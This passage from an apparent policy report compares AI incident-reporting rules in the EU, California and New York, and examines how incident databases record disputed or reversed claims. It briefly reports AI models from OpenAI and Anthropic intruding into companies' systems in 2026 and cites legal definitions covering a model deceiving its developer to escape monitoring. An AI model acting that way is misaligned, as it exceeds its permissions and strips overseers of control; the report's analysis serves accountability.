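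Under this test, some later corrections matter less than they seem to. If a harm required both a misbehaving model and a careless operator, as the AI intrusions of 2026 probably did, the model still counts as a cause after investigators discover the carelessness. The first report would be incomplete, but it would be wrong only if the harm would have happened without the model's misbehavior.

The article also covers less than its list of harms suggests. It excludes AI built into cars and aircraft. Under the draft, a provider of AI for power or water systems would report only breaches of fundamental rights, because other laws already require incident reports in those sectors. The Commission's example of such a breach is software that rations electricity by household income and cuts off poor districts. A European version of the Cruise crash or the Oldsmar scare would therefore mostly fall under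 other laws.

It is also unclear how far Article 73 applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed parts of the AI Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late. A law-firm guide, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems, which include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. But the timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list Article 73 among the exceptions to the general start date of 2 August 2026. Read literally, the timetable has required providers of high-risk systems to report incidents since August 2026, although the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do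 not apply until December 2027. The duty probably has little practical force until then.

Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those made by OpenAI and Anthropic, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice calls for an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

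California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The definition is narrow. It covers loss of control over a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine how it works), if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can qualify without hurting anyone, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in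 a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The intrusion into Hugging Face injured nobody, so California's law would have required a report only if OpenAI's models had deceived the company under those conditions.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies these definitions but not California's timing. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that it did. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) says that California, by contrast, requires companies to report only definite incidents. SB 53 is less explicit because it never defines "discovering", but a cautious company lawyer would probably read it that way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026,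 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rules | Trigger | Certainty about the cause | First deadline | Who receives the report | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, Annex 13 | Aircraft accident | None at first | 30 days for the preliminary report | Countries involved; the public gets the final report | Country must reopen the case for significant new evidence |
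| NIS2 | Significant cyber or service incident | None at first, "likely" cause in the final report | 24 hours | National cyber team or authority | Required updates end with the final report |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Reasonable likelihood; suspicion for a death | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority or AI Office, then the Commission | Complete report follows an incomplete one; no clause on withdrawal |
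| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Not defined | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | Developer may amend |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Developer may amend |

None of the three AI laws requires a company to withdraw a report that has proved wrong. The California and New York laws provide, in nearly identical words, that a developer that discovers information after its initial report "may file an amended report". New York does require corrections to a different filing, the statement in which large developers must say who owns them and whom to contact. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to correct false information in that statement.

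### A wrong cause discovered on day 40

Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI agent, built on a frontier model, to sort emergency calls. A call about a heart attack ends without an ambulance being sent, and the caller dies. Judging by the logs, the agent appears to have closed the call against its instructions, and the companies involved report this on day 1. On day 40, engineers find that a fault in the telephone exchange had cut the line and that the agent had only recorded the end of the call. No single event would fall under all these rules, so the comparison assumes that each one applies.

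Air accident investigators would have sent a preliminary report by day 30 that included the log entries but gave no cause. They would have described the exchange fault in the final report, perhaps ten months later. If they had discovered the fault only after publishing it, they would have had to reopen the case.

Under NIS2, the ambulance service would send its notification by day 4 and its final report, naming the agent as the likely cause, by about day 34. The correct explanation arrives six days too late to be included. The service could volunteer it, and the authority could ask for it, but Article 23 does not require another report.

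The AI Act works better if the provider marked its first report as incomplete, because the provider must then send a complete one, which would presumably include the fault. A provider that had sent a full report on day 1 would have no clear duty to send another. The authority would also have acted already, since it must take "appropriate measures" within seven days of a notification. It might have restricted the agent on day 8, more than a month before anyone knew about the exchange. Article 73 does not require the authority to review that measure, although a company could raise the new evidence under the EU's general rules on product surveillance. A developer following the code of practice for general-purpose models would be in a better position, since it would have to send regular updates until the case was resolved.

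In California, if "discovering" an incident means being sure of it, the developer could have spent the first 40 days investigating, and might have found the exchange fault and never reported anything. That would have avoided a false alarm, but the same delay would have been dangerous if the agent had been closing calls. In New York, the log entries would probably support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, so the report would be due on about day 4. Both states would let the developer amend the report on day 40 or leave it unchanged.

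New York needs a duty to correct more than California does because its threshold is lower. Errors in first reports could also enter official statistics. Both states will publish yearly anonymised summaries of the incidents they have reviewed, California from 2027 and New York from 2028, and neither law has a rule for counting a report whose stated cause turned out to be wrong.

Adding a duty to correct reports would be simple. A company that learns a stated cause is probably wrong could have, for example, five working days to tell the authority, and the authority could be required to inform everyone it sent the original report. NHTSA's crash-reporting order already requires carmakers to send updates when important listed details change. The authority's duty matters as much as the company's, because American homeland security officials never sent a correction to the readers of their 2011 intelligence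 report on the Illinois water pump.

### Penalties and secrecy

Reporting laws mostly favour reporting early, even though an early report may be wrong. A company that waits risks a fine for being late. Under NIS2, notifying an authority does not by itself increase an organisation's liability. Providing "false or grossly inaccurate" information is a serious infringement, but the word "grossly" allows for an honest mistake on the first day. Failing to notify is also a serious infringement, and the maximum fine for the most important organisations must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

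California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident or for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The ban on false statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption would protect the developer in the example on day 1. The developer would lose that protection if it repeated its original account on day 41, but leaving the old report on file would probably break no rule. New York has the same exemption and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. It also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor caused the harm, so a company that blames its own model in a hasty report can still change its account in court.

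Legal penalties are therefore a fairly weak reason to stay silent. Publicity is a stronger one, and both states address it by exempting incident reports from public records requests. In California the reports can go to legislators and the governor, but CalMatters reported that even these copies may omit what companies call trade secrets. Confidentiality protects a company that makes an honest early mistake, but it also makes the mistake less likely to be found, because researchers, competitors and victims cannot compare the report with what they know. Cruise's omission came to light in 2023 because a second agency had seen more than the first and alerted it. New York's office may, but need not, share reports with other agencies, which could allow the same kind of check.

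Supporters of confidentiality often cite its good record in aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided crashing after the same error six weeks earlier, but only United's pilots had been warned. The FAA then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA removes names and identifying details before sharing a report. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except for accidents and crimes, and it usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within 10 days. The system has collected more than two million reports, many of them about near misses that investigators would not otherwise have heard of.

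That is good evidence that people report more when they trust the recipient, but weaker evidence that the reports are accurate. NASA does not verify most of them and warns against using them to estimate how often incidents happen, since people choose whether to report and some do so mainly for the protection. NASA's analysts can telephone a reporter with questions until they remove the identifying details. After that, nobody can ask the reporter about an error, so it may never be corrected.

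The comparison with AI companies is also weak because only a handful of them train frontier models, so a technical description of an incident may well reveal which one was involved, whereas a report about an unnamed pilot at a busy airport could describe thousands of people. Confidentiality makes more sense for individual employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for critical safety risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and monthly updates on any investigation. Employees can therefore report a suspicion, but the company only has to report an incident once it has discovered one.

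Aviation gives confidentiality to people who report near misses but publishes its findings on serious accidents. California and New York instead keep reports of the most serious AI incidents secret. The states could keep the first report confidential, when it is most likely to be wrong, and publish a summary once the facts are established.

### Who would check the report

Even a duty to correct depends on someone finding the error, and under all three AI laws the company does most of the checking. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposed that developers keep activity logs and other records and give them to investigators on request. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Arnold and Llerena went further and called for a federal investigator.

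The best evidence for such a body comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that the US Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 and modelled loosely on the NTSB. The board investigated how Chinese hackers had used a stolen Microsoft key to read American officials' email. Microsoft had announced in September 2023 that the key had probably leaked through a file saved after a software crash. The company later realised that it had no evidence of such a file containing the key, but it corrected the announcement only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

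The same board also showed that this arrangement is fragile. It could not compel testimony and relied on companies' cooperation. In January 2025 the department dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone networks. An AI investigator would need legal powers and some protection from the officials and companies it might embarrass. METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic were useful, but they depended on terms the companies had accepted.

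Cost is probably the easiest objection to answer. The NTSB employs about 400 people and spends roughly $140 million a year to handle well over a thousand accidents. A body that took on only a few serious AI incidents could be much smaller, though it would have to pay enough to attract people who could otherwise work for the companies it investigates. New York has chosen to fund its new office by charging large developers a share of the expense.

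Access to evidence is harder to secure than after an aircraft crash, because a company can update a model or overwrite its logs within hours. Under the AI Act, a provider must tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The Commission's draft gives overwriting training data and modifying log files as examples. The reporting provisions in California and New York contain no similar rule. Preserving files may not be enough, since the most informative tests of the 2026 intrusions involved rerunning the models under changed conditions. An investigator would also need secure use of the model and the computing power to run it.

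Companies would object that this exposes trade secrets, and for an unreleased model the concern is serious, because a leak could help criminals as well as competitors. The NTSB handles a milder version of the problem by letting manufacturers help gather facts while its own staff write the analysis. Critics worry that this lets manufacturers influence the inquiry, and the risk would be greater with AI, where often only the developer's staff understand the system well. If investigators inspected the model on the developer's premises and had the right to publish conclusions but not technical details, leaks would be less likely, though the investigators would depend on the developer's experts just as much.

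A blame-free investigation might also let companies off lightly. Nguyen and colleagues fear that talk of rogue agents obscures corporate responsibility. American aviation law separates investigation from liability by barring the NTSB's conclusions from damages lawsuits but allowing much of the factual evidence. The same division could work for AI, and it would leave prosecutors free to pursue their own cases, as California's attorney general is doing with OpenAI.

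New York could try a modest version without waiting for Congress. The RAISE Act lets the state's new office consider rules requiring further information after a critical safety incident. The office could use that power to require preserved logs and a follow-up report on the cause, so it could check the first report against them.

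## How AI incident databases handle disputed and reversed reports

California and New York exempt companies' AI incident reports from public records requests, so researchers and journalists will keep relying on public databases. These draw mainly on news stories, court papers and company statements, some of which later prove wrong. Human editors write the records at the nonprofit AI Incident Database and have a rule for reversed reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) sorts news stories by machine and has much less in place for handling later corrections.

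### From a source to a record

An editor at the AI Incident Database starts with a source, such as a news article or a court filing, and stores its text without rewriting it. If the database already has a record of the event, the editor adds the source to it. Otherwise the editor writes a new record with a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and fields for the AI system, its developer, its user and its victims. The second version of *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), dated 1 October, sets out this procedure. One source is enough if it supports the essential facts.

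AI incident database editors describe their records as "publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm", without committing to judge them. A record therefore shows that somebody made a claim, much like a crash report in NHTSA's public database.

Editors have to decide whether AI played a part in an incident, so they ask whether that particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The European Commission's draft guidance uses a similar test. By this test, AI played a part in the 2026 intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, whoever was to blame. The Texas Tesla crash would have met the test based on the early reports about Autopilot, but not after the NTSB showed that the owner was driving.

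The guide normally excludes thought experiments, failures confined to tests, security demonstrations that harm nobody, and totals that nobody can trace to particular events. These rules would keep out the Air Force drone, the PromptLock prototype and the claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks. An editor might not have needed the retraction to reject the drone story, since Colonel Hamilton's original account described a simulation. But an editor who had seen only the screenshots that left out the simulation could easily have accepted it.

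### What "reportedly" tells a reader

Atherton and McGregor want editors to match their wording to the evidence. A claim in a lawsuit stays "alleged" while the case is pending and after a settlement in which the company admits nothing. Editors should state directly what a court has formally found or a company has admitted.

Actual records follow this less closely. One record title on the AI Incident Database's page *Large language model developers* uses "Reportedly" for Claude Opus 4.7's compromise of a real company's systems, although Anthropic itself disclosed the intrusion. Another title describes lawyers for the businessman Mike Lindell as "Reportedly Sanctioned" over a court brief, although a judge had publicly fined them $3,000 each. Editors may have written both titles before the October version, but readers cannot use "reportedly" to identify doubtful claims when it also appears before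 undisputed facts.

The description of the Lindell case is more informative because it keeps both of the judge's explanations for the brief's defective citations: improper use of AI and gross carelessness.

### When the claim about AI fails

Under section 9.3 of the guide, if later reporting undermines a central claim, editors should stop adding material or revise the record to show the uncertainty. If the evidence no longer supports any AI involvement, the record "may need to be reclassified or removed from the incident collection". This goes further than the AI reporting laws, but "may need to" leaves the decision to the editors, who have no deadline.

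Users may also be unable to tell that a record has changed, because notes about later developments, including corrections, are "always optional". Elsewhere, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to correct errors transparently and not to silently change which event a record covers. An editor who switches a record to a different event should therefore leave a note, but one who changes only the stated cause could reasonably think a note is unnecessary.

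When editors merge two duplicate records, the retired record's number redirects users to the surviving one. The guide describes no redirect for a record that editors remove because its claim failed. Someone who follows an old citation might never learn that the database once accepted the claim, or why the editors dropped it.

A record removed from the website remains in the copies that researchers have already downloaded. The guide advises them to note the date of their copy and to check important findings against the live site. A researcher who did so would notice that a record was gone, but could not tell whether editors had found the claim false or only judged it out of scope.

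### Doubts that editors cannot resolve

Many records will never be clearly reversed. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed the more than 750 incidents then in the database to find those that did not fit its rules easily.

Paeth and colleagues argue that some uncertainty is unavoidable. Outsiders often don't know which version of a model was running or how many people it affected. Sometimes nobody can find out, because the operator kept inadequate logs or someone destroyed them. Causes are even harder to establish, since the editors' test depends on what would have happened without the AI, which nobody can observe. They therefore expect gaps to remain even where the law requires reporting.

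The extent and severity of harm can be just as unclear. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended, and an editor could count the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. Damage to public debate is even harder to record, because a reviewer often cannot tell whether it happened or was only possible. Reviewers also disagreed about how to classify harms, and better definitions reduced the disagreement but did not end it.

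Paeth and colleagues recommend recording uncertainty about incidents. In one of the two classification schemes they studied, reviewers mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential", keep the passage they relied on and note their reasoning. A later reviewer can then raise or lower the rating without starting again. For systems that fail repeatedly in the same way, Paeth and colleagues suggest linking similar events as variants of a known incident.

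At the time, reviewers had applied that scheme to 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database. Paeth and colleagues acknowledged that the core editing method did not explicitly address such uncertainty. The 2026 guide still relies on wording and optional notes rather than a separate field for confidence. Paeth and colleagues chose difficult cases to illustrate the problems and did not estimate how many of the 750 records were doubtful or wrong.

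### Sorting the news by machine

OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a very different system, as it stood in September 2025. A commercial service collects more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. One OpenAI model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into "incidents", where AI led to harm, and "hazards", where it plausibly could. The models then classify each article separately, and the event receives the most common label. Another model writes the title and summary from three articles by prominent outlets. The system processes about 1,000 events a day and keeps either 10 or 30 of them (the OECD gives both figures).

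The OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate, and its voting rule gives each one equal weight. If ten outlets repeat a false claim and two publish the correction within the same few days, the rule selects the false claim.

The monitor's entry on PromptLock contains five articles from 4 to 6 September 2025, after ESET had updated its announcement. The OECD models labelled three of the articles as describing a hazard and two as describing an incident. The explanation for one of the incident labels was that such ransomware had already caused data theft and disruption. The overall label, "hazard", is correct, but if the models had labelled one of the three hazard articles an incident instead, the university's experiment would have counted as an incident.

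Late corrections are a particular problem because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that the monitor will probably misfile later articles as a separate event. The summary dates from when the entry goes online. Hamilton's retraction came soon enough for articles about it to join the original entry, but the corrections about PromptLock and the Copenhagen drones came too late.

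News of ESET's August announcement would therefore belong in a different entry from the September articles. The September entry contains no link to an earlier entry and no correction note, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the OECD ever listed PromptLock as a criminal attack or later changed that listing.

ESET handled this better on its own website. *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025) now has a dated update above the original announcement, so readers can see both what the company first claimed and what it learned later.

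Automated classification can also carry old errors from one database into another. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) run a language model over the AI Incident Database's sources, and MIT's *Incident view* displays the resulting categories, severity scores and "classification confidence". This confidence score applies to the category, so it can be high even when the story is false. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared language models with expert reviewers, and acknowledges that the models occasionally invent details. Because the MIT system reads the original sources, correcting an incident's description may not affect the system's output unless the editor also attaches a source that reports the correction.

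### Two false citations in Nebraska

In *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026, the defence brief cited two cases that do not exist. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reported that the lawyer admitted checking too little and could not explain the citations, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that section of the brief. The court did not decide where the citations had come from. It struck them out, along with the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel.

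Axis Intelligence, a company that publishes a tracker of language model failures, nevertheless included the case among 48 incidents. According to Newsroom America, Axis's entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but listed generative AI as the system involved. Axis's published rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing where they came from.

One of Axis's checks requires a model to find an exact quotation in the judgment. This can confirm the words are there, but not that they support the category. Nobody outside the company knows whether this check, another rule or a human editor let the case through. The account comes from a single news service, which received no response from Axis, though it links to the judgment and the tracker. The tracker showed a total of 47 in one place and 48 in another, so Axis may already have been correcting it.

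The lawyer's denial does not rule out AI use. Nine months earlier, the same court had ruled on another brief full of false citations, in a divorce case. The opposing side said that AI had produced them, according to FindLaw's *Prososki v. Regan*. When a justice asked the lawyer in that case whether he had used AI, he said no, then admitted days later that he had, according to VinciWorks' *When AI lies*. In Legal AI Governance's *Prososki v. Regan*, an entry in another online tracker, the field for the AI tool gives the denial and the opposing side's claim but not the admission.

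Journalists can also describe AI use with more certainty than the court did. Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) calls the filings "AI-authored", while the judges wrote "potentially AI-generated". The lawyer's admission supports that headline, but the same wording about *State v. Smith* would have no such support.

The federal case *LNU v. Blanche* falls between the two. The AI Incident Database's record on *AI-assisted legal research systems* preserves the court's view that unlicensed brief writers had probably used AI.

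| Case | Evidence about AI use | How a database recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| *State v. Smith* | Lawyer denied it, court did not decide | Axis listed generative AI as the system |
| *LNU v. Blanche* | Court thought it probable | AI Incident Database kept the word "probable" |
| *Coomer v. Lindell* | Judge cited AI misuse or gross carelessness | AI Incident Database gave both explanations |
| *Prososki v. Regan* | Lawyer denied it, then admitted it | Legal AI Governance gave the denial and the opposing claim |

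With a yes-or-no field for AI involvement, editors would have to record these four cases identically or guess. Language models are known for inventing citations, so AI may well be the most likely explanation in *State v. Smith*, but a dataset should distinguish a likely explanation from an admission.

### How two wrong records can create a trend

One doubtful entry among 48 hardly affects the total, but it matters more when researchers divide a database into small categories and compare them over time. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, does this with 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks.

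Suppose that a database lists 4 incidents of a certain type in one year and 6 in the next, and that editors wrongly blamed AI in 2 of the later 6. The apparent growth is 50%, but the true number has not changed. If *n₁* and *n₂* are the two yearly counts and *w* of the second year's records are wrong, the error in the growth rate is

n₂ / n₁ − (n₂ − w) / n₁ = w / n₁

The same two mistakes therefore do less damage in a larger category:

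| First year | Second year | Apparent growth | Growth without the 2 wrong records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 50% | 0% |
| 40 | 60 | 50% | 45% |
| 400 | 600 | 50% | 49.5% |

Counts as low as 4 and 6 also vary by chance, so nobody should read much into them even when every record is right.

Slow corrections can also create apparent growth in larger categories. Suppose that each year brings 100 real incidents and 20 misattributed ones, and that editors take about a year to find and remove the mistakes. A researcher who downloads the data before the latest year has been corrected will see 100 incidents for the previous year and 120 for the latest. This looks like a 20% rise even though the number of real incidents did not change, and the same false rise will appear every year. The researcher could avoid this by comparing the counts recorded at the same interval after each year ended, such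 as six months, but only if the database keeps the date of every correction.

Missing incidents distort trends in the opposite direction. Incidents go uncounted when a company leaves AI out of its account or nobody checks a lawyer's denial. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to use the number of records to measure how safe a company or product is, because coverage depends on publicity, language and the editors' capacity.

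### What a correction record should contain

A database could deal with most of these problems by attaching a short correction record to any entry whose facts change or come into dispute. For the Texas Tesla crash it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Confirmed. A Tesla hit a tree in Spring, Texas, on 17 April 2021, and two men died. |
| Status | Reattributed |
| AI involvement | Very unlikely, based on the NTSB's data and road test |
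| April 2021 | Constable reports an empty driver's seat. AI involvement: possible. |
| 10 May 2021 | Video shows the owner getting into the driver's seat, and Autosteer will not switch on at the site. AI involvement: unlikely. |
| 21 October 2021 | NTSB announces that both front seats were occupied. AI involvement: very unlikely. |
| 8 February 2023 | NTSB blames the intoxicated driver. Status changes from "open" to "reattributed". |
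| Notice | Sent to subscribers and included in the next download |
| Availability | Original entry kept at the same address, left out of AI incident totals |

The status field needs only a few values, such as open, disputed, confirmed, reattributed, retracted and unproven. Confidence in AI involvement needs a separate field because the event can be certain when the cause is not. In *State v. Smith*, the false citations are confirmed and the role of AI is undetermined. Editors should also record why a report was withdrawn, since a source may have retracted its story or the database's editors may have misclassified an accurate one.

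Editors already judge AI's role when they admit a record and again when they apply section 9.3. Some may still object that a confidence rating would make them judges, which the AI Incident Database tries to avoid. The rating could mostly report what others had found or claimed, such as whether a court had found that AI was used, the operator had admitted it, or only an opponent had alleged it. A company's denial alone should change the status only to "disputed", because otherwise companies could clear their records by issuing statements.

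Keeping withdrawn entries can also continue to harm people who did nothing wrong. The couple whom police wrongly arrested over the Gatwick drones would probably not want a permanent page about it, even one marked "withdrawn". Editors can remove names and still preserve the claim, its source and the reason it was withdrawn. They should also put the corrected explanation at the top, since readers tend to keep relying on a false account when nothing replaces it.

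Incident databases could follow the example of scientific journals. Under guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics, a journal normally leaves a retracted paper online, marks it clearly, and links it to a notice that gives the reasons and identifies who is retracting it. If an investigation is unfinished, the journal can publish an "expression of concern", which resembles the "disputed" status. Journals remove a paper only in rare cases, for example when it is defamatory or could endanger health. MIT's removal of the paper on AI-driven ransomware was inadequate by that standard, because the note in its place did not explain what was wrong.

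Journals' experience also suggests that marking the original page isn't enough. In 2021 the information scientists Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited work after its retraction. Only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Many of the writers had probably saved the paper earlier and never returned to the journal's website. People who download an incident database also work from saved copies, so each new download should include a list of changed and withdrawn records. A researcher's software could then check every incident number in a study against that list before publication.
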